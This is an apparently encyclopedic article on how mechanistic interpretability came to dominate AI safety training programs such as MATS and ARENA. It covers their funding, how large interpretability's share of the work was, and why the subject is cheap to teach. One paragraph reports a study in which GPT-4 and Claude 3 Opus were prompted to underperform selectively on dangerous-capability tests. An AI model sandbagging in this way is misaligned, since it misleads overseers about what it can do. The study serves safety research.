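# Interpretability as the main entry route in philanthropically funded AI safety training programs

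## Mechanistic interpretability, the training programs and their funders

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of its technical researchers entered the field through fellowships and courses that last from a few weeks to a few months. Philanthropists largely fund these programs, and for several years the most popular subject in many of them was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network's inner workings produce its behavior.

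### What mechanistic interpretability is

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of these numbers. Training gradually changes them until the outputs are good. Developers design the training process, but the finished network gets its answers by a method they did not design and mostly do not know.

Interpretability is any research into what happens inside a neural network. Mechanistic interpretability is more demanding because researchers try to identify the network's internal features (the things it represents, such as a language or a place) and the computations that lead from them to an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even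 on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely.

One early finding concerns modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 5 makes 2. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, and colleagues studied a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that had learned to do such sums. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 12 if the result came out too large. The network used trigonometry. It turned each number *a* into a point on a circle, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), for a handful of frequencies *w*, and then combined two numbers with an identity from school mathematics:

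cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then selected the answer *c* that gave the largest sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over its frequencies, and that sum peaks when *c* is the correct reading on the clock. Nobody had programmed in this strategy, and as Sharkey and colleagues point out, researchers understood it only in retrospect.

Large models are much harder to analyze. Single neurons are difficult to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. They hope each entry will stand for one thing, but they still have to guess what each entry does and test the guess. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that the field still had considerable work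 to do before it met most of its goals.

Those goals interest safety researchers because people who could read a model's computations might catch signs of dangerous reasoning before the model acted on it. They might also change the mechanism responsible, or predict how the model would act in untested situations.

Other research agendas approach safety from outside the network. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, mainly by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge unaided, such as a very long computer program. In one proposal, called debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right.

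Evaluations can understate what a model is able to do, which makes it attractive to examine the model's internals. Teun van der Weij, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, in work that came out of the MATS training program, prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment is evidence that they can underperform selectively, not that they are inclined to. A tester who saw only the answers would still have judged the models less capable than they were. But explanations of a network's internals can also mislead. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in a project from the same MATS cohort, checked three published circuits, which are accounts of the parts of a network that carry out a given task. Two of the three failed to behave like the full model even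 on ordinary inputs.

### Fellowships and bootcamps

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a fellowship in which newcomers do research mentored by established researchers. It started as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and now operates in Berkeley and London. The main program is full time and lasts ten to twelve weeks. Applicants apply to streams, each led by one mentor or mentoring team with its own projects. Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week. MATS also provides offices, seminars, workshops and research managers, who help fellows plan their work and restart it when it stalls.

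The first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS. One fellow, Bilal Chughtai, worked with Lawrence Chan and Nanda to extend the clock-arithmetic result to other kinds of mathematical groups. They could describe the whole family of circuits that networks learned for the task, but which of those circuits a given network learned was arbitrary. Chughtai was later one of two lead authors on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

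By winter 2023–24 the program had grown to 63 fellows, then called scholars. MATS later counted 20 mentors for that winter, though an earlier list has 23 names. It accepted 15 percent of 429 applicants. Mentors mostly set their own questions and tasks for applicants, and their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent. For summer 2026 MATS announced its largest program to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That is 1.2 fellows per mentor, compared with more than four in 2022, but the comparison is rough because in some streams many mentors now supervise projects together.

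Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months beyond the summer, and about 80 percent of applicants in recent cohorts got one. For the autumn 2026 round, MATS arranges $7,680 a month for an extension fellow's stipend and housing, plus $8,000 a month for computing. The stream a newcomer enters can therefore determine what that person works on for a year or more.

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a bootcamp, a short taught course in the machine learning skills that safety work calls for. Its eighth run took place in London from May 25 to June 26, 2026. ARENA received 571 applications for it, and 26 people finished. The participants had a week for each of these:

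- the fundamentals of neural networks (optional);
- transformers and mechanistic interpretability, including replications of results from key papers;
- reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards;
- evaluations of language models, where participants build tests for dangerous capabilities;
- a capstone project, a short independent piece of work.

ARENA participants program in pairs for most of the taught material, with teaching assistants on call. The course is not quite entry-level, since twelve of the 26 participants held doctorates or were working toward one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or other fellowships. The final week also serves as careers advice, and in 2026 one of the two careers speakers came from MATS. Someone can do ARENA first and a mentored fellowship afterwards.

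Several other programs are similar. SPAR offers part-time mentored projects, mostly remote. LASR Labs puts small teams on full-time research in London, and AI Safety Camp forms teams around a mentor for a few weeks. Constellation, a Berkeley research center, runs the Astra Fellowship. Nonprofits run all of these programs, but the Anthropic Fellows Program is run and funded by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

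### Who pays

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. Earlier grants carry the old name. Coefficient's staff investigate and recommend grants, and its partner Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplies most of the money. At the time of the name change, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had given over $4 billion with the couple, across causes that include malaria vaccines and farm animal welfare.

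The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses from public information, estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety alone in 2025. Its figure for Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, is $60 million. It estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $35 million, and that Manifund, an online platform where independent regrantors choose projects, gave about $6 million.

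Open Philanthropy began to support MATS in April 2022, before the first full-scale cohort. The funder's public grant pages then give these amounts:

- November 2022: $1,538,000 for the third cohort, from Open Philanthropy.
- June 2023: $1,240,840 for the fourth cohort, again from Open Philanthropy.
- Winter 2023–24 program: $732,631 from Open Philanthropy to AI Safety Support, the charity that handled the scholars' stipends.
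- November 2023: $2,641,368 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), at that time MATS's legal sponsor, per Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*.
- May 2024: $2,381,609 to AI Safety Support, per Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*.
- June 2024: $3,382,029 to MATS itself, per Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*.
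- December 2024: $660,000 for research expenses, per Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*.
- March 2025: $2,321,550 for the winter cohort's research projects, per Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*.

These grants total about $14.9 million in under two and a half years, not counting the April 2022 grant and a separate one to BERI in June 2023.

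In its grant descriptions from November 2022 and June 2023, Open Philanthropy called MATS a program in "the field of AI alignment", the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. From the winter 2023–24 grants onward, it described MATS as a program in "the fields of AI alignment, interpretability, and governance". Open Philanthropy evidently knew that interpretability had become a large part of what it was funding, but nothing in these short descriptions suggests that it had asked for more of it.

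Most of MATS's cash donations have come from this one source. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists every cash donation since the program became an independent charity in 2024. Coefficient gave about $4.0 million of that year's $6.2 million, or 65 percent. That figure understates its part. The May 2024 grant went to AI Safety Support and never entered MATS's books, and BERI, which passed on $1.5 million in 2024, had received $2.6 million for MATS from Open Philanthropy months earlier. In 2025 cash donations more than tripled to $20.9 million, of which Coefficient and Good Ventures supplied $20.0 million, or 96 percent.

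The other donors gave much less. In 2025 BERI gave $450,000 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $289,000. Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, gave $584,000 in 2024. Longview is not listed, but it advises donors, who may well give under their own names. Manifund's donors gave only about $19,000 over the two years, but their money mattered more in winter 2023–24, when funding was short. MATS cut the stipend for that cohort from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more scholars, and credited Manifund donors, Open Philanthropy and DALHAP Investments with making the program possible.

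AI companies give MATS computing credits and staff time. MATS values Anthropic's 2024 credits at $35,000, Google's 2025 credits at $100,000 and OpenAI's March 2026 credits at $120,000. The staff time is probably worth more. In one large shared stream in summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and several nonprofits pitched projects to the fellows.

ARENA started much smaller, with a first grant of $18,800 from Open Philanthropy in February 2023. Later that year Open Philanthropy gave $223,569 to Conjecture, a London AI company, to host the course, and made a companion grant of $146,165 through AI Safety Support. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2024)* lists an award of £245,895 (about $318,000) for July 2024. Its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* lists £845,790 (a little over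 $1 million) for January 2025. Coefficient is the only funder ARENA thanks in its report on the 2026 course.

Coefficient's technical AI safety team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, also has its own MATS stream. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, its fellows work as junior grantmakers and help shape the team's strategy and future calls for proposals. The amount MATS can raise for a cohort depends partly on how much funders like the mentors.

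### Sixty scholars in a field of five hundred

This matters more because the field is small. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program, MATS compared its cohort of about 60 scholars with a field of about 500 technical researchers. One cohort was therefore equal in size to about an eighth of the field, and MATS runs more than one a year.

The ratio overstates how many people MATS added, because some scholars were already entering the field and not everyone stays. Of the scholars, 24 percent expected that without MATS they would have spent the winter on their own alignment research, and another 13 percent on alignment research with a mentor. Those who stay can soon become mentors themselves. Jessica Rumbelow, whose project in the 2022 cohort was about strange words that made GPT models malfunction, was a mentor by winter 2023–24. MATS itself warned that backing too many mentors with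 one style of research might unintentionally shape the makeup of the whole field. Just over half of the presentations at the end of the winter 2023–24 program were on interpretability.

People in the field disagree about whether that was a good use of the programs. Defenders say that interpretability projects gave AI safety a base of skilled empirical researchers. Critics say that the programs trained too many people for a single agenda, and that newcomers chose it more because it is fascinating than because they expected it to reduce the danger from AI. Some critics add that the work, and the people trained in it, have helped companies build more powerful systems.

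## How large the interpretability share was, and how it depends on what is counted

The four figures for interpretability's share of MATS's winter 2023–24 program are 52, 44, 37 and roughly 35 percent. They can all be correct because they count different things, and some define interpretability more broadly than others. The choice of figure affects the argument over whether the programs trained too many people for one agenda, since "more than half" suggests a heavier concentration than "about a third."

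### Talks, scholars, mentors and applicants

Talks and projects are the easiest things to count, because many programs end with presentations. Counting them shows what a program produced, but gives a project by four people the same weight as a project by one. To see how the field's workforce is changing, it is better to count scholars by what they worked on.

A count of mentors shows what a program offered, which can differ greatly from what its scholars did, because each mentor counts once regardless of how many scholars they take. In summer 2023, one MATS mentor found no applicant good enough and took nobody. The following winter, Neel Nanda took ten scholars.

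Popularity usually means what newcomers would choose for themselves, so the best measure would be applicants' interests before selection. MATS has reported such data for later programs. Among 1,331 people who applied for summer 2024 or the following winter, interpretability attracted more interest than any other subject. The evidence about applicants to the earlier cohorts is indirect.

### Narrow and broad definitions

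The narrow definition covers only mechanistic interpretability, and the broad one covers all interpretability. The interpretability share among eight papers that MATS features from its winter 2022–23 cohort depends heavily on which definition is used.

Four of the eight study a model only through its inputs and outputs, or do not study a trained model at all. They are a benchmark of 134 text-based games that measures how ruthlessly AI agents behave, a study of flattery in five AI assistants, a mathematical paper on rewarding honest predictions when the prediction can change the outcome, and a lie detector. Catching a lying model is also one of the hopes for interpretability, but this detector relies only on the model's answers. After a suspected lie, the researchers asked the model a fixed set of unrelated questions and fed its yes-or-no answers into a simple statistical classifier. Because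 they did not examine the model's internals, their work is not interpretability under either definition.

The other four papers do concern the inside of the network. Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of a few neurons at a time to find where seven language models represent more than 100 features. Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that solves mazes. They found eleven channels that track the location of the goal, and could partly control the network by changing those channels. Both papers fit the narrow definition reasonably well.

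The remaining two papers are about activation engineering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity while it is running to change what it writes. In one, Alexander Turner and colleagues compared a model's activity on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference to its activity on other text, which made the output more positive. This works even if nobody knows what computations the model is carrying out. A strict definition of interpretability would exclude both papers, and a broad one would include them, doubling the count from two of the eight papers to four. MATS picked these papers as highlights, so neither number is an estimate for the whole cohort.

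### The winter 2023–24 cohort

These are the four figures for the cohort of 63 scholars:

| Unit | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at the closing symposium | Broad | 52% |
| Scholars, by research topic | Broad | 44% |
| Talks at the closing symposium | Mechanistic only | 37% |
| Mentors | Mechanistic only | About 8 of 23 (35%) |

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, 2024) reports that 52 percent of scholars' talks were about interpretability and 37 percent were about mechanistic interpretability, so more than a quarter of the interpretability talks were about other kinds of interpretability. Scholars gave ten-minute talks over two days, and interpretability filled the whole first day.

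The figure for scholars comes from Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, in the discussion below the retrospective. His breakdown was:

- interpretability, 44 percent;
- evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, 18 percent;
- oversight and control, 17 percent (control means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers);
- agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, 8 percent;
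- formal verification, which aims at mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, 3 percent.

In a cohort of 63, 44 percent is about 28 people. The next-largest group had about 11.

Interpretability's share of the talks was higher than its share of the scholars, even though both figures use the broad definition. This may be because one talk could count under several headings. MATS had allowed this at its previous symposium, and its wording for the winter, that a talk "featured" interpretability, suggests that it did so again. Kidd's five shares of scholars add up to 90 percent, which suggests that he gave each scholar only one heading. Shared projects are a less likely explanation, because Nanda's scholars worked in pairs, and a single talk per pair would have pulled interpretability's share of the talks below its share of the scholars. It is also possible that some scholars did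 not present.

One project from the cohort could easily have caused this kind of discrepancy. MATS credits four fellows with work on gradient routing, a training method in which researchers decide which parts of a network each piece of training data may change. The team used it to make a network's internal layout easier to read, to remove a capability by deleting one region, and to supervise a system that learns from rewards. A talk on gradient routing could reasonably count as both interpretability and oversight, but a count that lists each person once would add all four fellows to whichever heading the counter chooses.

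Some people are as hard to classify as their projects. Thomas Kwa, another fellow that winter, worked on proofs of a small transformer's accuracy that relied on a mechanistic analysis of the model. He also worked on a paper, unrelated to interpretability, about errors in the reward signal that developers use to train language models.

The mentor figure is the roughest of the four. One of the mentors estimated in an online comment that about 8 of the 23 worked on mechanistic interpretability, a count that involves some judgment calls. When the same person counted mentors for the next cohort, they left out themselves and Stephen Casper because neither focused on interpretability in a narrow sense, although MATS had listed both under it. Casper's work with five fellows in the winter cohort illustrates the difficulty. The team searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would bring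 out harmful behavior, then trained the model to behave well despite them. The method works on the model's internals, but its purpose is to make the model more robust, and it need not explain how the model works. The total number of mentors is also uncertain. MATS later counted 20, which would make the same eight people 40 percent.

Nanda argued that the number of scholars matters much more than the number of mentors, because streams differ so much in size. He had ten scholars, and the other 22 mentors had 53, an average of 2.4 each. Suppose the eight mechanistic interpretability mentors were Nanda and seven people with streams of average size. They would have had about 27 scholars, or 43 percent of the cohort. One large stream could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between 35 percent of mentors and Kidd's 44 percent of scholars. This may not be the true explanation, because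 Kidd counted all interpretability and not only the mechanistic kind, but it shows that the two figures do not conflict.

All four figures leave out a group that would raise the share considerably. Before the main program, Nanda ran a remote training course of about five weeks. He accepted 30 people, ten of whom became scholars, and another 14 audited the course knowing they could not continue. The other streams had no such course that winter. If none of the 34 who did not continue joined another stream, MATS gave some training to 97 people, and about 62 of them, nearly two-thirds, were learning or doing interpretability. This count is generous, since a short remote course is much less than a fellowship, but it is relevant to how many newcomers the program introduced to the subject.

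### MATS before winter 2023–24

Half a year earlier, mechanistic interpretability had not been the largest subject. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported that about a third of the final projects in the summer 2023 cohort involved evaluations or demonstrations, and about a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. That cohort had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. The breakdown came from the symposium talks, and they warned that the talks left out some scholars' work and that some projects fit more than one category.

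Under the narrow definition, interpretability's share of talks nearly doubled in six months, from 20 percent in the summer to 37 percent the following winter. Comparing the summer's 20 percent with the winter's 52 percent would exaggerate the change. Because the programs are small, a couple of large streams could account for the increase. If each symposium had fifty talks, the difference would be eight or nine of them. Sixteen of the 23 winter mentors were also new to MATS.

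Interpretability as a whole may not have come second in summer 2023. MATS lists activation engineering as a separate area for that cohort, so the one-fifth figure presumably excludes it. In the winter, interpretability work that was not mechanistic added 15 percentage points to the share of talks. A similar addition in the summer would have brought the total to about 35 percent, level with evaluations. One reader of the summer figures complained at the time, about evaluations as much as interpretability, that MATS was concentrating on projects with clear feedback at the expense of more speculative and neglected ones.

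MATS's summaries of the two cohorts before that describe the people and activities but do not break the research down by subject. MATS features only two papers from summer 2022. One of them, a study of how networks learn mathematical groups, is mechanistic interpretability research.

The original announcement, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), suggests that the organizers mainly had something other than interpretability in mind. They wrote of developing people's ability to do "alignment theory research", and wanted to support many different agendas so that they would not all fail for the same reason. The six mentors they named were Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong; Nanda was not among them. Six research posts from 2022 link back to the announcement, and one of them has interpretability in its title. Six posts are far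 too few to calculate a share from, but they give no reason to think that interpretability dominated the first full-scale cohort.

Interpretability was more visible by winter 2022–23, when Nanda had joined the mentors and scholars organized their own study group on mechanistic interpretability. According to a section heading in The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda at one point mentored nine people simultaneously through the program. That would have been about 15 percent of either the winter 2022–23 cohort, which had 58 fellows, or the summer 2023 cohort.

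On the available counts, interpretability reached its highest share at MATS in winter 2023–24. The peak may have been brief, because MATS set out to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability in the next program.

### Segerie's counts from 2023

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught newcomers at the ML4Good bootcamps of the French group EffiSciences, published several other counts in a long 2023 critique of interpretability. He used them to argue that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work.

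Segerie wrote that 14 of the 16 capstone projects at ARENA in June 2023 (88 percent) were about interpretability. That same summer, mechanistic interpretability made up a fifth of the projects at MATS. Segerie did not list the ARENA projects or say how he classified them, and he was unsure whether some activation engineering counts as interpretability. But even if he misjudged three or four projects, at least 10 of the 16 would still have been about interpretability.

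The contrast with MATS has more to do with what each program asked of its participants. A MATS scholar that summer had won a place with a particular mentor, and the mentors covered a dozen research areas. An ARENA participant picked a short project at the end of a six-week course. ARENA's organizers acknowledged afterwards that mechanistic interpretability had taken up a very large part of the course, and they planned to cover other safety agendas in more depth. The 14 projects therefore show what people did when they had just learned mechanistic interpretability and had little time to learn anything else, which is weak evidence about what they went on to work on.

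Segerie's other precise figure is for Apart Research, which runs short AI safety research events called hackathons. He wrote that its interpretability hackathons tended to draw 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. He credited the figure to Esben Kran of Apart and said it excludes a hackathon on governance.

This ratio compares attendance per event, not interpretability's share of all participants. Suppose an ordinary hackathon draws 100 people and an interpretability hackathon draws 312. If Apart held one interpretability event and three others, interpretability would account for 51 percent of all participants. If it held one and nine others, the share would be 26 percent. Segerie did not give the number of events behind the average, and if there were only a handful, the two decimal places mean very little.

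The ratio reflects what newcomers wanted to do more closely than the MATS and ARENA figures, because mentors did not have to choose the participants and nobody had to complete a course first. But a weekend is a much smaller commitment than a fellowship, so people may have spent one on interpretability without wanting a career in it.

Segerie added two observations without numbers. He wrote that at the end of the last three ML4Good bootcamps, the students all started out interested in interpretability. He admitted that he had steered too many people toward the subject, so their interest was partly a result of the teaching. He also wrote, citing a Twitter post, that the interpretability streams at MATS were among the most competitive. Competitiveness depends on the number of places as well as applicants, so a stream with few places can be competitive without being especially popular.

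At least one reader who rejected most of the rest of Segerie's argument agreed that, on his numbers, junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. This reader still thought interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of how neural networks work.

### Which claims the counts support

The safest claim is that interpretability was the largest subject at MATS in winter 2023–24. Kidd's figures show more than twice as many scholars in it as in any other area, so reclassifying a few doubtful cases would not change the ranking. It is also fair to say that interpretability dominated ARENA's capstone projects in June 2023 and drew unusually large numbers of people to Apart's hackathons.

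Whether interpretability was ever a majority depends on what is counted. Most of the winter talks at MATS featured interpretability, but most of the scholars were working on something else. Mechanistic interpretability alone did not reach half on any of the four measures for that cohort. Interpretability accounts for well over half of the people MATS taught only if the count includes those who took Nanda's training course.

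The MATS cohorts don't establish that mechanistic interpretability was the most popular subject for several years, as people in the field often say. The counts cover a shorter period, and the evidence for 2022 consists of lists of mentors and selected papers. At MATS, mechanistic interpretability was behind evaluations in summer 2023 and ahead of them the following winter, and MATS expected interpretability to remain its largest research track in summer 2024. The claim may still be true of what newcomers wanted to work on, since the hackathon and ARENA figures both support it.

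"Popular" may also be the wrong word for interpretability's share, because a program that recruits different mentors will get a different mix of research, whatever the average newcomer prefers. A commenter on the retrospective who worked in AI policy argued that the research interests of a MATS cohort depend on whom MATS picks, and that its choice of mentors gave interpretability too much weight and governance too little. As a counterexample, the commenter cited the ERA fellowship, which was planning to put two-thirds of its fellows on governance projects.

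ERA also shows why a claim about training programs in general needs evidence from more than MATS, ARENA and a series of hackathons. None of the counts here covers SPAR, AI Safety Camp, LASR Labs or the programs of Redwood Research, a Berkeley research organization whose machine learning bootcamp was one of the models for ARENA's curriculum. MATS is large enough that its mix of research topics matters by itself, but it does not represent programs that have other mentors and choose projects in other ways.

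Whether interpretability was over-represented depends on what it is compared with. One possible comparison is the rest of the field. If 44 percent of established researchers also worked on interpretability, MATS would have been reproducing the field's existing mix. MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical researchers but did not break that total down by agenda, so the estimate cannot show whether this was the case. Segerie was less confident that interpretability was over-represented among senior researchers than among junior ones, although he noted active teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo Research. When MATS called mechanistic interpretability "relatively over-represented" in the winter cohort, it was comparing the 37 percent of talks with the mix of research it thought would do the most good. A more exact count of talks or scholars would not show whether that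 judgment about the field's needs was right.

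## Why interpretability is cheap to teach to newcomers

Interpretability dominated ARENA's capstone projects in June 2023. One practical reason is that a beginner can finish a small interpretability project within days on hardware that costs little or nothing. That makes interpretability convenient for a bootcamp, even if other work would do more to reduce the risk from AI.

A newcomer's first research project has four separate costs:

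- the computing power that the experiments need;
- the software that someone has to write or learn before the first experiment;
- the prior knowledge that the project calls for;
- the time to a first result, meaning one that could prove the newcomer's guess wrong.

On most of these measures, interpretability takes fewer resources to teach than reinforcement learning. It has no clear advantage over evaluations, which ARENA's recent participants thought they could learn on their own in much less time.

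### An exercise in activation patching

Activation patching is a standard first exercise. The researcher runs a model on two nearly identical prompts, copies one piece of internal activity from the first run into the second, and sees whether the output changes. If it does, that piece carried some of the information that differs between the prompts.

Introductory exercises often use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier words to later ones. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example by Neel Nanda, the first prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which should end with "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so it should end with "John". The model gives every candidate word a raw score, called a logit. The exercise tracks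 Mary's logit minus John's, and each extra point in this difference multiplies the odds of Mary over John by about 2.7. The difference is +3.337 for the first prompt, making Mary about 28 times as likely as John, and −3.202 for the second, making John about 25 times as likely as Mary.

Both prompts have the same length and call for a name, and they differ in a single word. Whatever the model does to work out that a name comes next, it does in both runs, so patching picks out the parts that decide which name. The procedure is:

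1. Run the model on the first prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the second prompt, but replace one head's output with the saved one. The later layers then compute with the replacement.
3. Record the new logit difference, *D*.
4. Convert *D* into a normalized score.
5. Repeat for every other head.

The score compares the change with the full distance between the two original runs:

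score = (*D* − (−3.202)) / (3.337 − (−3.202)) = (*D* + 3.202) / 6.539

A head scores 0 if patching it changes nothing, and 1 if patching it alone turns the answer from John to Mary as strongly as the first prompt did. If patching one head moved the difference from −3.202 to −1.24, it would score 0.3. GPT-2 small also has a bias of about one point toward John over Mary in any sentence, but this constant cancels out of the formula.

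Patching each head separately takes 144 short runs (12 layers of 12 heads), plus the two original runs. The model has about 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. (TransformerLens lists 80 million, which appears to leave out the vocabulary table.) At four bytes each, the parameters take up half a gigabyte, and the saved activity for such a short prompt adds about 20 megabytes. An ordinary gaming GPU has 8 gigabytes or more. Each run takes roughly 4 billion arithmetic operations, so few that most of the time is spent starting the run. At 20 milliseconds a run, the whole experiment takes about three seconds. Patching each head separately at each of the 15 word positions would take 2,160 runs, or about 45 seconds.

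Beginners can also check their answers, because researchers at Redwood Research have already traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. In TransformerLens's rough summary, the circuit finds the names, identifies which one occurs twice, and predicts the other. The task has become one of the most studied in mechanistic interpretability.

The 144 scores are easy to overinterpret. Across the demo's eight prompts, the odds in favor of the right name ranged from about 6 to 1 to about 320 to 1, so one pair of sentences is a poor sample. The choice of second prompt and of measure can change which heads look important. The heads also interact. When the Redwood researchers disabled the heads they thought were mainly responsible, other heads changed their behavior and made up for much of the loss. A good follow-up for a beginner is to try a sentence that mentions both names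 twice. The rule "choose the name that occurs once" gives no answer there, so the model's response tests whether the rule describes its behavior.

### The same costs in other subjects

Patching takes little computing power because it requires no training. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes of memory just to run, which a good gaming GPU can hold. Training the whole model with the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes, and reinforcement learning from human feedback often requires additional models as well. Some methods need less memory because they train only a small set of added parameters, and textbook reinforcement learning exercises use tiny networks that learn in minutes. A beginner can study reinforcement learning on modest hardware, but a first project applying it to language models soon becomes expensive.

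An evaluation may need no GPU, since the tester can pay a company to run the model. A thousand questions that use 500 tokens (word fragments) each would cost $1.50 at an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens. Long tasks cost far more. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 of computing to solve one task in MirrorCode, a programming benchmark from the research groups Epoch and METR. A newcomer testing the abilities that now worry people most could therefore spend more than one running patching experiments on GPT-2 small all summer.

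Interpretability's biggest advantage over other areas used to be its software. It has a free library that gives access to a model's internals with one line of code. In reinforcement learning, a program can run without errors and still learn nothing, and beginners struggle to tell a bug from a bad choice of settings. ARENA participants mostly use the settings that the course supplies because they don't have time in a week to find their own. A simple evaluation needs only a list of questions and a scoring rule, and for harder ones ARENA teaches Inspect, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute.

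Interpretability has less of an advantage in how much prior knowledge it requires. A beginner has to be comfortable with vectors and matrices and know how a transformer works inside, whereas someone can write a first set of test questions for an evaluation without either. Reinforcement learning has its own body of theory, and ARENA's summer 2026 participants rated their knowledge of it lowest on arrival, at 3.0 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for both interpretability and evaluations.

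Interpretability's advantage in time to a first result is greatest over conceptual work, which uses argument or mathematics to clarify what could go wrong with advanced AI and what would prevent it. Conceptual work needs almost no computing or software, but newcomers can't run a program to check whether an idea is wrong, so they depend on experienced people for feedback. Even experienced people can spend months on a dead end. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall working at Redwood on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, a proposal for training a model against failures without first finding the exact inputs that cause them. For a while they used no machine learning models at all, and the project failed.

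Evaluations produce a number as quickly as patching does, but the number may not mean much. ARENA's 2026 participants often felt that the evaluations exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track, and some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. In a patching experiment, newcomers can at least compare the result with the same model's unpatched answers to both prompts.

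### Libraries, problem lists and exercises

Nanda's library TransformerLens did much of the work of setting up experiments, so newcomers didn't each need an expert to do it for them. Users can load more than 40 open models by name, save nearly all of a model's internal activity from a run, and attach a short function, or hook, that changes the activity at any chosen point. According to its documentation, the library is designed to keep the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as small as possible, partly so that research feels like play.

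An early tutorial required little of beginners. In *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, written during the MATS winter 2022–23 program, Heimersheim (2023) promised to bring readers up to speed on practical research in one weekend. They needed some Python, an understanding of transformers, and a free Google Colab account to run the code. The example prompt mentioned someone called Alex Hart and broke off after a second "Alex", leaving the model to supply the surname. A second prompt changed the surname to Carroll. Copying the activity at one position, halfway through GPT-2 small, from the second prompt into the first made the model answer "Carroll". Repeating this across layers and positions tracked where the surname information moved. In a two-layer model, Heimersheim then identified two heads that work together to copy the surname, and suspected a second mechanism that would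 take more experiments to confirm.

Coming up with a research question is harder than following a tutorial. Nanda published a list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and in talks he suggested projects that newcomers could start at once. One was to take a neuron that seems to respond to French text and check whether it ever responds to anything else. Another was to train a tiny network on a simple mathematical task and work out what it had learned. These suggestions let newcomers put off learning to choose their own problems, which Nanda thinks takes much longer than learning to run experiments.

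Nanda's guide for beginners, updated in September 2025, sorts research skills by how quickly a person gets feedback on them. Writing and debugging an experiment gives feedback in minutes or hours, deciding when to abandon a project takes weeks, and learning to have good research ideas takes months. Nanda therefore recommends at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, then research in sprints of one or two weeks. A reader who follows this schedule would complete several small projects within two months. Nanda is an enthusiast with a stake in the field, but there is some evidence that others can start this quickly. In 2023, about 70 applicants to Nanda's MATS stream completed a task that called for 10 to 20 hours of interpretability research.

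The guide sends beginners to ARENA's exercises for most of the practical work. These are free online notebooks that mix explanation with code for the student to complete. Other organizers can build courses on them. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes one in Finland, where 12 people worked through ARENA's curriculum remotely for five weeks, then spent a sixth week together on research. Teachers don't need to be specialists. One former ARENA participant had worked through only two of the five interpretability notebooks but later helped teach the subject by skimming the start of the others, though the participant admitted this was a bit frantic.

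### Redwood's bootcamps

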